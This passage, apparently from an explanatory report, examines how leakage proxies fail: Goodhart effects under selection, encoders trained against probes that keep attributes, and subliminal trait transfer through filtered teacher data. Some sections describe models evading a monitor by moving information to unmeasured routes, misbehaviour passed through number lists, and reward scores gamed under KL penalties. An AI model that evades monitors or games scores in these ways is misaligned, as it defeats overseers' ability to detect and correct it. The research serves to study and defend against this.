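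El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule that, for power-law errors, selection can become counterproductive once the selected fraction is smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal. Even with a correlation of 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% could be counterproductive. The rule leaves out constant factors that could make this percentage several times smaller, but a high correlation among ordinary candidates is not enough to justify very strict selection.

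The problem can also start only under much stricter selection. In one of their examples, where the goal had a power-law tail too, the harm appeared only when selecting about one candidate in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the measure works very well under strict selection. This cannot happen with leaks, because a leak cannot be smaller than zero. For the same reason, a normal distribution of leaks is at best an approximation.

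Accuracy and AUC always lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't stop errors from determining which score is lowest, even if it rules out long-tailed errors. Choosing the lowest score depends only on the order of the scores, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*. Squeezing all the scores into a narrow range without changing their order therefore leaves the winner unchanged, even if its test crashed.

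Gui and colleagues also calculate that when a team picks the highest-scoring of 64 candidates, almost half of the winners come from the top-scoring 1% of all possible candidates. If the score is misleading only for the top 0.1%, the fault affects about 2% of choices among 20 candidates and 63% of choices among 1,000. A validation study of a few dozen systems would probably miss the fault.

### When the error depends on the leak

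The assumption that fits leakage scores worst is that the error is independent of the size of the leak. The log-loss score described earlier equals the mutual information minus the information the guesser missed. A guesser can always score zero by ignoring the observation, so a sensible one misses somewhere between none and all of the leak. If a system leaks 8 bits, for example, its score can be anywhere from 0 to 8. The possible error therefore grows with the leak, and apart from sampling noise it always makes the system look safer.

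Suppose that 5 of 100 candidates leak nothing, 80 leak 8 bits openly, and 15 leak 8 bits in a form that the guesser can't read. Twenty candidates tie for the lowest score, and 15 of them leak 8 bits. Choosing from these twenty reduces the chance of releasing a leaky system from 95% to 75%, but the team will still probably release a system that leaks 8 bits and scores zero.

Stricter selection can also raise the share of leaky systems among those that pass, even without extreme errors. Suppose half the systems have a leak of 0 and normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The other half have a leak of 1 and normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A gate that passes scores below 0 lets through 50% of the safe systems and 37% of the leaky ones, so 42% of the systems that pass are leaky. A stricter gate, at −2, passes 2.3% of the safe systems and 15.9%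 of the leaky ones, so 87% of the systems that pass are leaky.

Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normal but their spread depends on the true value, strict enough selection favours whichever value has the widest errors, even if it is worse than a random pick. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that equal spreads do not fully prevent harm from selection. In their worst case, the errors have the same mean and variance at every value of the goal, but the tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Stricter selection then makes the goal worse without limit. In leakage testing, the harm would be finite because a leak cannot exceed the whole secret, but selection could still favour the largest leaks.

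Majka and El-Mhamdi work out the effect of dependence when leak and error are jointly normal. The real share of the improvement becomes:

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

Here a is the variance of the leak, b is the variance of the error, and c is their covariance. If c is negative, the error tends to lower the score more when the leak is larger. With a = 1, b = 9 and c = −1.5, the share is −1/14. Picking the lowest of 100 scores then lowers the score by about 6.6 units but increases the leak by about 0.5.

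This cannot happen if the leak varies more than the error, which is the condition for their benign result. It would also be easy to notice, because the score and the leak are negatively correlated even before anyone selects on the score. The example with two groups is more dangerous because score and leak are positively correlated across all its candidates, and only the strict gate does harm.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case with heavy-tailed errors that are largest when the goal is smallest. If the goal is the amount of protection, stricter selection drives the expected protection towards zero, and lighter tails make it fall faster. Doubling the selection threshold cuts the expected protection to a quarter when the tail exponent is 3, and to a sixteenth when the exponent is 5. Making the errors less extreme may therefore not help if they still favour the leakiest systems.

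Some evidence suggests that dependence between a score's error and the true quality matters in practice. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) examined reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers during training. The scores appeared to have light tails. With independent errors, light tails should make optimisation safe, yet Gao and colleagues had found that too much optimisation against small reward models made answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think dependence explains the discrepancy, though they did not test this directly.

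### Training and unmeasured routes

All these results assume a fixed pool of candidates. But training produces new systems, and a system trained to close one route for information may open another.

A toy model illustrates this, though it does not describe any particular system. Suppose a system performs better when it passes on information about the secret. It can send a units by a route the test measures and b units by a route the test does not measure. Its performance gain is ln(1 + a + b), so each additional unit helps less than the last. Training maximises this gain minus a penalty of 0.10 for each unit sent by the measured route and 0.125 for each unit sent by the unmeasured route.

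Without a penalty, the system uses only route a because each unit of it subtracts less from the objective. It increases a until the marginal gain, 1/(1 + a), equals the 0.10 subtracted per unit. This happens at a = 9, so both the score and the total leak are 9.

The developer then adds a penalty for every unit on route a. As the penalty rises to 0.025, the system still does better with route a and gradually reduces a from 9 to 7. Over this range, the score matches the total leak exactly. Beyond 0.025, the system does better with route b, so it stops using a and sets b = 7. The score falls to zero, but the total leak stays at 7, only two ninths below its original level. Increasing the penalty further has no effect.

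If the developer had checked the score against the true leak at small penalties, the two would have agreed perfectly. The switching point depends on the cost of route b, which the developer may not know. That cost also determines how much of the improvement is real:

| Cost of route b, per unit | Final score | Final leak | Reduction in the leak |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.101 | 0 | 8.9 | 1% |
| 0.125 | 0 | 7 | 22% |
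| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 89% |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The leak can even grow if the second route is hard to set up but easy to use, like a code that two people have to agree on first. Suppose route b takes an effort of 0.8 to set up and then 0.05 per unit. With no penalty, the system still uses route a. A penalty of about 0.02 makes it switch to route b, with b = 19. The score falls from 9 to zero, while the leak more than doubles.

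Substitution cannot happen if there is no second route, for example when the observer sees a single number and the test captures everything that number reveals. It also cannot happen if the system gains nothing from passing on the information, or gains less than it would lose by using any other route, because training then does not favor replacing the closed route. The repair itself can still move a leak, as masking moved the chip's leak from the average power to the variance.

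Limited resources can cause a similar shift in the developer's own work. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* discusses a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. If a proxy counts only some valuable features, and all the features compete for the same resources, maximising the proxy drives the uncounted ones to their minimum. In leakage testing, the features could be the levels of protection on different routes.

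In Neth's example, two features x and y must satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the proxy counts only x. Maximising the proxy gives x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If both features start at 3, their sum falls from 6 to 4.25, but if both start at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Neth concludes that maximising a proxy eventually does harm if some uncounted feature is currently above its minimum and losing it would leave things worse than they are now. Leaks meet this condition more easily than the sum suggests, because an attacker can choose the least protected route. If x and y measure the protection on two routes, maximising x leaves the second route with none from either starting point.

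Developers often try to limit such effects by penalising the KL divergence between the trained model and the original. Kwa and colleagues prove that this can fail when errors in the score are heavy-tailed. A model can then be almost identical to the original and no better at the true goal, yet achieve an arbitrarily good average score by very occasionally producing an output whose score is far too good.

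A log-loss leakage score could be vulnerable to this, since one confident wrong guess can add any number of bits to the guesser's loss. If one output in 1,000 adds 1,000 bits to the loss, the average leakage score falls by 1 bit, although the other 999 outputs reveal as much as before. A cap on the loss would prevent this. The theorem shows only that such models exist, and Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely find a different solution.

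### The case for proxies under moderate pressure

Most of the results showing harm involve extreme selection, and few teams choose among a million candidates. Even with the crashing attack, selection helped up to about 20 candidates, and at 100 it was still better than a random pick. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that choosing the best of a limited number of outputs avoids severe failure for a broad class of reward distributions. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that even a proxy carrying little information about the true goal can improve results if the optimiser's capabilities are sufficiently limited, but it predicts catastrophe from a sufficiently capable optimiser.

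Experiments also give proxies some support. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all involving programming. In the worst case, the gap was about 17 percentage points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was about as good as their new measure of the top scores at predicting where a limit on selection would help, which is encouraging for conventional validation. However, the experiment cannot show what happens with more than 32 answers per question.

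Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small simulated environments on imperfect proxies for the true reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. The researchers explain the declines geometrically. An agent can at first improve the proxy and the true reward together, but once it reaches the limits of what is possible in the environment, it can improve the proxy further only by moving along those limits, which may reduce the true reward. A decline is less likely the closer the two rewards are.

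They also derive a rule for stopping before any decline. It worked in every experiment but gave up 10% to 44% of the reward on average. The rule requires an upper bound on how far the proxy differs from the true reward, and offers no protection if that bound is too low. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that serious failure is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI hard. The experiments do not settle this, because they used much simpler systems or much weaker selection.

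Karwowski and colleagues count a failure only when the true reward falls below an earlier peak. That standard is too low for a leakage gate. The toy system with a leak of 7 and a score of zero meets it, because the leak fell from 9 and never rose again, but a gate would pass that system as having no leak.

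## Removing an attribute by training against a probe

In the toy system above, a penalty on one route drove the score to zero but left most of the leak in place. Adversarial removal applies the same kind of penalty to a neural network. A developer who wants to keep a model from using people's race or gender trains the model so that a probe fails to predict that attribute. The probe's accuracy often ends up near chance, but a second probe can still recover the attribute from the finished model.

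### How adversarial removal works

The method uses three networks. An encoder turns each input, such as a tweet, into a list of numbers called a representation. A task classifier uses the representation to predict something useful, such as whether the tweet is positive. A probe is trained to predict the protected attribute from the same representation.

The probe learns to make its own loss as small as possible. The encoder and the task classifier learn to minimise a different quantity:

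task loss − λ · probe loss

The encoder's loss therefore falls when the task classifier does better or the probe does worse, and λ sets how much the probe's performance counts. Researchers call this a min-max objective because the probe is trained to minimise its own loss while the encoder is trained to maximise it.

Gradient reversal, which Ganin and Lempitsky proposed in 2015, trains all three networks together. Ordinary training works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss. Gradient reversal adds a layer between the encoder and the probe that passes the representation forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. The probe still learns to predict the attribute, while the encoder learns to make that prediction harder.

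If this worked perfectly, the representation would be independent of the attribute, and no probe of any design could beat guessing.

### A fresh probe on the frozen encoder

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether training against a probe removes an attribute. They trained encoders on about 160,000 tweets to predict either a tweet's sentiment or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the tweet author's race, gender and age. They used dialect as a proxy for race, with labels that an earlier project had estimated from the author's location and words. They balanced the data so that random guessing would be right half the time and the task label gave no clue to the attribute.

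During training, the probe's accuracy stayed around 50%. In the sentiment and race experiment it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze that encoder and trained a fresh probe of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets the encoder had never seen.

The other experiments gave similar results. The last column shows how much of the original excess over 50% the training removed, as measured by the fresh probe.

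| Task and attribute | Fresh probe, no removal | Fresh probe, after removal | Excess removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 59% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 39% |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 16% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 22% |

A developer who looked only at the training probe's accuracy would have concluded that nearly all of the excess was gone. This was a realistic mistake. Elazar and Goldberg point to a paper from the same year that reported only that accuracy.

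They also tried training against stronger probes. For sentiment and race, enlarging the probe's hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000 did not help, and neither did raising λ. Training against five probes lowered the fresh probe's accuracy to 54.8%, but training against two raised it to 57.4%. For age, training against the 8,000-unit probe left the encoder leaking slightly more than with no removal at all (59.8% against 59.4%). With ten probes, the encoder could not learn its main task. Some settings reduced the leak for some attributes, but none removed it completely.

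### Why the fresh probe wins

One possible explanation is that the encoder overfit, hiding the attribute only in the tweets it was trained on. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training and testing new probes only on those tweets. The probes still reached 58.1% to 64.3% accuracy, so the attribute was recoverable there too.

A better explanation is that the encoder learned to evade one probe, which was itself changing during training. At each step, the correction the encoder receives depends on the probe's current weights. The encoder can lower the score by moving the information to a form those weights don't detect, and the probe then has to learn to detect it.

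A very small example shows how this can go on forever. Suppose the secret is +1 or −1 and the encoder outputs w times the secret. The probe multiplies what it sees by u and guesses that the secret has the sign of the result. The probe is right when uw is positive and wrong when uw is negative, so it adjusts u to raise uw while the encoder adjusts w to lower it. The slope of uw is w in the direction of u, and u in the direction of w. So u changes at the rate w, and w changes at the rate −u. Starting from u = 0 and w = 1, the solution is:

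u = sin t, w = cos t

The two weights move in a circle, and uw is positive for exactly half of each turn. The probe's average accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as if the encoder revealed nothing. But w is zero only at two instants in each turn. If the developer freezes the encoder at any other moment, a fresh probe can learn the sign of w and then always be right.

Real encoders are far more complicated than this example, and the accuracy of Elazar and Goldberg's probe stayed near 50% instead of swinging between extremes. But training can fail to settle outside the example too. Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, cite proofs that training two opposed networks simultaneously does not converge unless the developer adds further terms to the objective. Rare words may also have contributed to the leak. The tweets that fresh probes consistently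 classified correctly contained rarer words, which the encoder may have seen too few times to learn to disguise.

Friedrich, Köhn and colleagues (2019) ran into the same problem with hospital notes in *Adversarial Learning of Privacy-Preserving Text Representations for De-Identification of Medical Records*. When they trained an encoder with gradient reversal, then froze it and kept training the probe, the probe could always recover the attribute. They switched to freezing the encoder while the probe trains, then freezing the probe while the encoder trains. This gives the probe time to adapt to the encoder's changes, but a developer still has to test the final encoder with a probe that the encoder wasn't trained against.

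Training a language model against a monitor of its written reasoning can cause the same problem, lowering the rate of flagged misbehaviour without removing the misbehaviour.

### Word vectors without a gender direction

A developer could instead choose a fixed measure, which training or a simple calculation can bring to zero. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two attempts to do this for word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words by how people use them. Subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he" gives a gender direction. A word's gender score is how far its vector points in that direction, so "nurse", for example, would lean towards "she".

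Bolukbasi and colleagues' method sets this score to zero for every word that is not gendered by definition. GN-GloVe, by Zhao and colleagues, trains new vectors that concentrate gender in a single coordinate, which the user then deletes. Both methods greatly reduced the score without lowering performance on standard word-similarity tests.

Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest original scores, half male and half female, and used a standard algorithm to sort their vectors into two groups without any information about gender. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others.

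| Vectors | Grouping matches gender | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before Bolukbasi's method | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| After Bolukbasi's method | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Standard GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

The methods changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most words as close to one another as before. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but its neighbours still included "receptionist" and "caregiver". A model that learns from these vectors could therefore still treat stereotypically female words alike.

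The two tests also rank the methods differently, with GN-GloVe hiding gender better from the grouping algorithm but worse from the classifier. All of these words had extreme scores to begin with, so the percentages would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. Removing a single direction is also weaker than exact linear erasure, which defeats every linear probe but not necessarily nonlinear ones such as this classifier.

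### Recovering censored attributes

An attacker can do more than train another copy of the probe. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to tell men from women in about 23,000 photographs of faces and used adversarial removal to hide race. A probe identified race correctly 62.2% of the time without removal and 53.3% with it, compared with 42.5% for always guessing the most common race. The network's accuracy on gender barely changed.

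They then built a stronger attack. The attacker first trained a separate, uncensored model to predict race from other photographs, then trained another network to convert each censored representation into the internal values that the separate model produces for the same photograph. Predicting race from the converted values raised accuracy to 59.4%, reversing about two thirds of the apparent improvement.

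The conversion receives nothing about a photograph except its censored representation, so it cannot add information about the person pictured. The information was already in that representation, and the earlier probe had failed to use it. In the terms used earlier for log loss, the removal had increased the part of the leak that the guesser missed.

Increasing the weight on removal made the sensitive attribute easier to recover, both on the faces and on a set of restaurant and business reviews. The conversion was less effective against another approach, which penalises an estimate of mutual information instead of a probe's success. Accuracy on race rose only from 53.3% to 54.3%. But this approach lowered accuracy on gender by about two points, and on a face-recognition task it cut the model's accuracy from 77% to 30%.

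A developer also cannot train against an attribute that does not vary in the training data. When Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on faces of a single race, probes still recovered the race of new faces about 61% of the time, almost as often as from the network trained on all races.

The same pattern appears in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (Paul, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers predicted the age of mice from gene activity while trying to hide the animal's sex, the tissue, the sequencing platform and the study. To make the training probe a strong attacker, they updated it five times for every two updates that trained the encoder against it. The correlation between the probe's predictions and the true attributes fell during training, but logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, still recovered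 a considerable amount of information about the attributes from the finished representation.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the training probe may have had too little capacity, or that some of the attributes were correlated with age. Capacity alone is an unlikely explanation, since the fresh probe was a logistic regression, which is much simpler than the network used as the training probe. The training had some effect, since in most cases the fresh probe became less accurate as the weight on removal increased. Two of the researchers have applied for a patent based on the adversarial approach, so they had little incentive to report that it leaks.

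### Error or uncertainty as the target

Another flaw in the usual objective is that it rewards the encoder for making the probe wrong. Suppose the attribute has two equally common values. A probe that gives each value a probability of 50% has a loss of 1 bit. If the encoder makes the probe give the true value a probability of only 1% every time, the loss rises to 6.6 bits, which counts as a large improvement under the objective. But anyone who reverses the probe's guesses will always be right, as with the stories whose writers had tried too hard to hide a word.

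Roy and Boddeti propose training the encoder to maximise the probe's entropy, or uncertainty, instead of its error. For a binary attribute, entropy peaks at 1 bit when the probe gives each value a 50% probability, and falls to 0.08 bits when it gives one value 99%, whether or not that value is correct. The encoder is therefore not rewarded for pushing the probe's error above 50%. Its objective also doesn't require the true attribute, because entropy depends only on the probe's output.

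When the attribute has three possible values, the error target can also fail to distinguish a hint from no hint. Roy and Boddeti compare a probe that assigns the values probabilities of 0.33, 0.17 and 0.5 with one that assigns 0.33 to each. If the first value is the true one, both probes have the same loss. But the uneven probabilities have an entropy of 1.46 bits and the even ones 1.58 bits, so the even ones score better only under the entropy target.

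In *Adversarial representation learning for synthetic replacement of private attributes*, Martinsson, Listo Zec and colleagues (2020) show the difference with points drawn from two clouds. The secret is which cloud a point came from, and a filter may move each point a limited distance to hide it. When they trained the filter to maximise the adversary's error, it moved the points across the boundary into clear clusters. When they trained it to maximise entropy, it moved them towards the boundary. Their own method adds a second step that gives each point a new value of the attribute at random, so an observer who sees the new value learns nothing from it about the old one.

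If the probe were always the ideal guesser, the two targets would be the same, since its average loss and its average entropy both equal H(S|Z). They differ when the probe lags behind the encoder, and that is when the encoder can exploit it. But entropy still depends on the particular probe, and one that has learned nothing and always answers 50% gets a perfect entropy score.

Friedrich and colleagues chose a compromise, which penalises the encoder for any difference between the probe's loss and that of random guessing. This removes the reward for reversal, but if the probe is overconfident, the penalty can be small even when the attribute still leaks. A probe that assigns 99% probability to every guess and is right 85% of the time has an average loss of about 1 bit, the same as a coin toss.

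The benefit of switching the target from error to entropy has varied widely. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) collects published results for both targets. The largest gain was on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where an adversary's accuracy was 16% after entropy training and 80% after error training. But the paper lists identical results for error training on an unrelated dataset, so the 80% may be a copying mistake. On the Adult census data, an adversary recovered the protected attribute 65% of the time after entropy training and 68% after error training. On two other datasets the targets tied, at 80% and 57%. With Klein and Nabi's own method, the adversary's accuracy was 62% on Adult, and 70% and 20% on the other two. Their method also maximises ordinary entropy on these three datasets, but it gives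 the encoder a separate compartment for sensitive information and discards the compartment after training. The design of the encoder may therefore matter more on these datasets than the choice between error and entropy.

### When the attribute is correlated with the task

In the cases so far, the leak remained because training failed to remove the attribute. If the attribute is correlated with the task label, removing it completely also necessarily lowers accuracy on the task. Roy and Boddeti give the example of hiding gender while predicting whether someone has a beard.

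Suppose a fraction π₀ of one group and π₁ of another have a positive label. If the representation is independent of the group, the classifier must give positive predictions to the same fraction, p, of both. In a group where the true fraction is π, at least |p − π| of the predictions must be wrong. Adding the error rates of the two groups gives:

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |p − π₀| + |p − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

Elazar and Goldberg ran a second set of experiments with correlated labels. In their example, men wrote 80% of the positive tweets and 20% of the negative ones, so 80% of men's tweets and 20% of women's were positive. If an encoder hides gender completely, the error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 60%. With groups of equal size, it can be at most 70% accurate.

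After removal, their encoder for sentiment and race predicted sentiment with 76.8% accuracy. If the race data had the same 80/20 split, this accuracy alone proves that the predictions depended on race. On balanced tweets, where sentiment gives no clue to race, a fresh probe still identified race correctly 60.6% of the time, which confirms that the representation revealed more than the sentiment.

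Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the downside of removing an attribute on five tables of personal data and two chest X-ray tasks. For their main results, they widened the gap between the groups by deleting half of one group's positive cases. In the tables, this was the group with the lower share of positives. They compared several removal methods and relied mainly on the one that came closest to working, which aligns the groups with reversible transformations instead of training against an adversary. They then trained five new probes and kept the highest score.

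The table gives their results for Dutch, one of the datasets. The "within outcome" probe predicts a person's group among people with the same label.

| Training | Task AUC | Probe AUC, everyone | Probe AUC, within outcome | Gap in error rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| Groups look alike overall | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Groups look alike within each outcome | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.03 |

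Making the groups look alike overall brought the usual leakage score almost to chance. But an observer who knows a person's outcome could identify the group slightly better than before. The same happened on two of the other four tables.

The 80/20 example shows why. Suppose the representation is a single bit that equals 1 for half of each group. The most accurate such bit is 1 for five eighths of the men with positive labels and for no other men. It is also 1 for all the women with positive labels and three eighths of the other women. The bit alone reveals nothing about gender, but anyone who sees a 0 and knows that the person's label is positive can be certain that the person is a man.

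Aligning the groups within each outcome avoids this, and it lowered AUC by at most 0.03 across the datasets. The representation may still reveal the group, but only as far as the outcome does. That may be enough for a developer concerned with fairness, and Parikh and colleagues argue that complete removal is the wrong goal whenever outcomes differ between groups. It may not be enough for privacy, because with an 80/20 split, a representation that reveals the label perfectly and hides everything else still lets an observer guess the group correctly 80% of the time.

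Overall alignment also depends on the population. Parikh and colleagues trained models on data in which both groups had the same share of positive cases, then tested them on data in which the shares differed. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions grew from 0.02 to 0.19, although the models had not changed. A gate that tests on balanced data can therefore pass an encoder that leaks when deployed on a population where the shares differ.

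## Traits passed on through filtered training data

Developers often train one language model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. If the teacher has a trait they do not want to pass on, they can first filter signs of it out of the text. The amount of the trait still visible in the text is then a leakage score. The leak itself is unusually easy to check, because researchers can train a student on the filtered text and see whether it acquires the trait, much as a fresh probe showed what an encoder had kept.

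Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Subliminal Learning*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 under a different title. In their best-known experiment, they told the teacher in its system prompt (instructions that apply to every conversation) that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of numbers, and a filter discarded any output that broke the required format or referred to owls. The filter removed 23% to 38% of the lists, according to Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*. Cloud, Le and colleagues then trained the student, a copy of the same model without the prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.

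After training, the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did, as Gisler, He and Qiu note in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026). Cloud and colleagues found that traits also passed through computer code and mathematical reasoning. Teachers trained to misbehave passed on their misbehaviour through number lists, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

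Most attempts to pass on a trait failed when the teacher and student were different models. The filter therefore probably didn't miss a reference to owls, since any capable model could have learned from it.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain the failures. The idea is easiest to see with an approximation from *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026). Suppose the student starts with weights θ and the teacher has weights θ + Δ, where Δ is the change that gave the teacher the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how much each output changes with each weight.

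If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The part of this change that points towards the teacher is proportional to:

ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, and it moves the student closer whenever their outputs differ. The argument applies to inputs on any topic, but it requires the two models to share a starting point, because otherwise Δ is not the difference between them.

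For example, suppose a model has two weights, both initially zero. The first determines which numbers it writes, and its liking for owls is the sum of the two. Training the teacher on text about owls raises both weights to 1, so its liking for owls is 2. Training a student to copy the teacher's numbers raises only the first weight to 1. The student's liking for owls is then 1, half the teacher's, although its training data contained only numbers.

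However, a student that is closer to the teacher may not have all of the teacher's traits. If the liking for owls were twice the second weight minus the first, the teacher would score 1 and the student −1. The argument also depends on the trait being in the teacher's weights. A teacher that loves owls only because of its system prompt has the same weights as the student, so the theorem applies only by analogy.

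### Faithful paraphrases

Number lists are unusual training data, so Gisler, He and Qiu tried ordinary sentences. They told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and they kept only those that scored above 0.95. They also removed words connected with the animal, such as "ocean", "swim" and "fin" for dolphins.

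Students trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases were compared with students of a neutral teacher. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points and the preference for eagles by 11.1. The preferences for elephants and wolves rose by only 2 to 3 points, and the 3.6-point rise for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then had the dolphin-loving teacher paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Its students still came to prefer dolphins, by 18.1 points more than the neutral teacher's students. For eagles, the figure was 12.8 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults produced no significant change, so frequent mention of the animals does not explain the preference.

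Another possibility is that the teachers had softened the insults. A stricter judge rejected about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found seven softened or reversed insults among the dolphin samples they checked and two among the eagle samples, under 0.5% in each case. But no people checked the paraphrases systematically, and small differences in style remained. For example, the dolphin-loving teacher used "your" 21 times in the unrelated sentences, while the neutral teacher used it twice. The margins of error also cover only variation between the 50 test questions, not between repeated training runs.

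### Banning one trace after another

Kim and Choi (2026), in *A balloon effect*, tested what happens when someone removes the visible traces of a trait one at a time. They used system prompts to give Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B 16 traits: eight emotions and a love of each of eight rare animals. The models then continued lists in six wordless formats, including three-digit numbers, punctuation marks and DNA-like strings.

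For each trait, the researchers looked for the character that the teacher overproduced most at a given position, compared with a neutral teacher. They banned that character while both teachers wrote new lists, then searched again. An excess counted only if it appeared in two separate batches of 12,288 answers and exceeded a noise threshold, which was half a percentage point for Qwen's numbers.

A Qwen teacher model that loved slugs wrote 8 as the second digit slightly too often. When that was banned, it wrote 3 too often as the third digit, and when that was banned too, it wrote 8 too often as the third digit. After the third ban, no excess was above the threshold. Of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, 131 had an overproduced character at the start, and in 102 of these a new one appeared after the first ban. No overproduced character appeared in 24 comparisons between neutral prompts.

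Part of this is arithmetic. Suppose the neutral teacher writes 8 and 3 with a probability of 10% each, while the slug teacher writes 8 with a probability of 14% and 3 with a probability of 10.4%. The excess of 3s is 0.4 percentage points, which is below the threshold. Banning 8 divides the neutral teacher's other probabilities by 0.90 and the slug teacher's by 0.86. The probability of a 3 rises to 11.1% for the neutral teacher and 12.1% for the slug teacher, so the excess grows to about one percentage point, which is above the threshold.

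Kim and Choi calculate that rescaling the original frequencies in this way accounts for 56% of the size of the newly opened traces in number lists, but only 12% to 13% in DNA-like and hexadecimal strings. A ban also changes the text the model has already written, and therefore what it writes next.

Many of the early traces were not specific to a trait, because telling a model to love almost anything makes it follow the pattern of a list less closely. To separate this general effect from trait-specific ones, the researchers applied the same bans to all eight of Qwen's animal teachers. Without a ban, two teachers overproduced a character in number lists that the others did not. With bans, this happened in 17 of 32 cases. As in the earlier toy model, closing one route opened another, although here nobody had trained the teachers to evade the bans.

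In a harsher test, Kim and Choi banned every digit while still asking for numbers. The snail teacher wrote "Snail, Snail, Snail". When they banned the animal's name, it wrote "snai", and when they banned the name's first three letters, it wrote "snill" and "snoo". Banning digits makes the task impossible, and a real filter would discard such answers, so the test shows where a trait can appear under extreme pressure, not what usually happens.

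Bans worked much better on teachers whose animal preference came from fine-tuning. These teachers mostly favoured the first fragment of the animal's name, such as "ch" for chub. After the researchers banned that fragment, they found no further trace of the preference.

### What the students learned

The traces matter only if students learn from them, so Kim and Choi trained students on lists from a raven-loving teacher and a snail-loving teacher. They scored each group of students by the log-probability of "raven" minus that of "snail", and measured transfer as the raven teacher's group score minus the snail teacher's group score.

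In one experiment, researchers forced both teachers to write the same numbers, so their answers could differ only in commas, spacing, list length and stopping point. The two teachers' answers were then identical, character for character, 92% to 93% of the time. The students still differed according to their teacher, but in the opposite direction. All five measurements were below zero, mainly because the raven teacher's students came to favour snails.

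The five measurements came from only three datasets, and a second pair of animals showed no effect or a weak one in the same direction. The trait did not pass to the students, which might satisfy a developer who cares only about that. But the data still carried information about which teacher had written it, even though comparing the numbers would have shown no difference.

Four other interventions had very different effects on the visible traces and on the students:

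| Intervention | Fall in visible difference between teachers | Fall in student transfer (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equalise the average first digit | 100% | None detected |
| Ban 4 characters at set positions | 4% | 36% (3–70%) |
| Ban 14 characters at set positions | 19% | 74% (42–106%) |
| Replace the output of 16 attention heads | 61% | 46% (20–72%) |

The visible difference is the average first digit in the first row, character frequencies in the next two rows, and the part of the output difference that appeared in both batches in the last row. A developer who used the average first digit as a leakage score would conclude that the first intervention had removed the whole leak, when transfer had not detectably changed. Using character frequencies to judge the wider ban would lead to the opposite error, because the developer would think it had barely worked when it had removed about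 three quarters of the transfer.

A better guide to transfer was how much more likely each teacher was than the other to have written its own dataset, averaged over tokens. This measure fell by 2% when the researchers equalised the first digit and by 47% under the wider ban. It correlated only moderately with transfer (0.41), and a filter that has only the text cannot calculate it, because the calculation requires access to both teachers.

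For the last intervention in the table, Kim and Choi changed the teacher's internal computation. They had traced the trait to 16 attention heads, components that carry information from earlier text to later text. While the teacher wrote, they replaced these heads' outputs with those the neutral teacher's heads would have produced. They then banned digits to see how often the name still appeared. The share of the raven teacher's answers containing "raven" fell from 9.2% to 1.3%.

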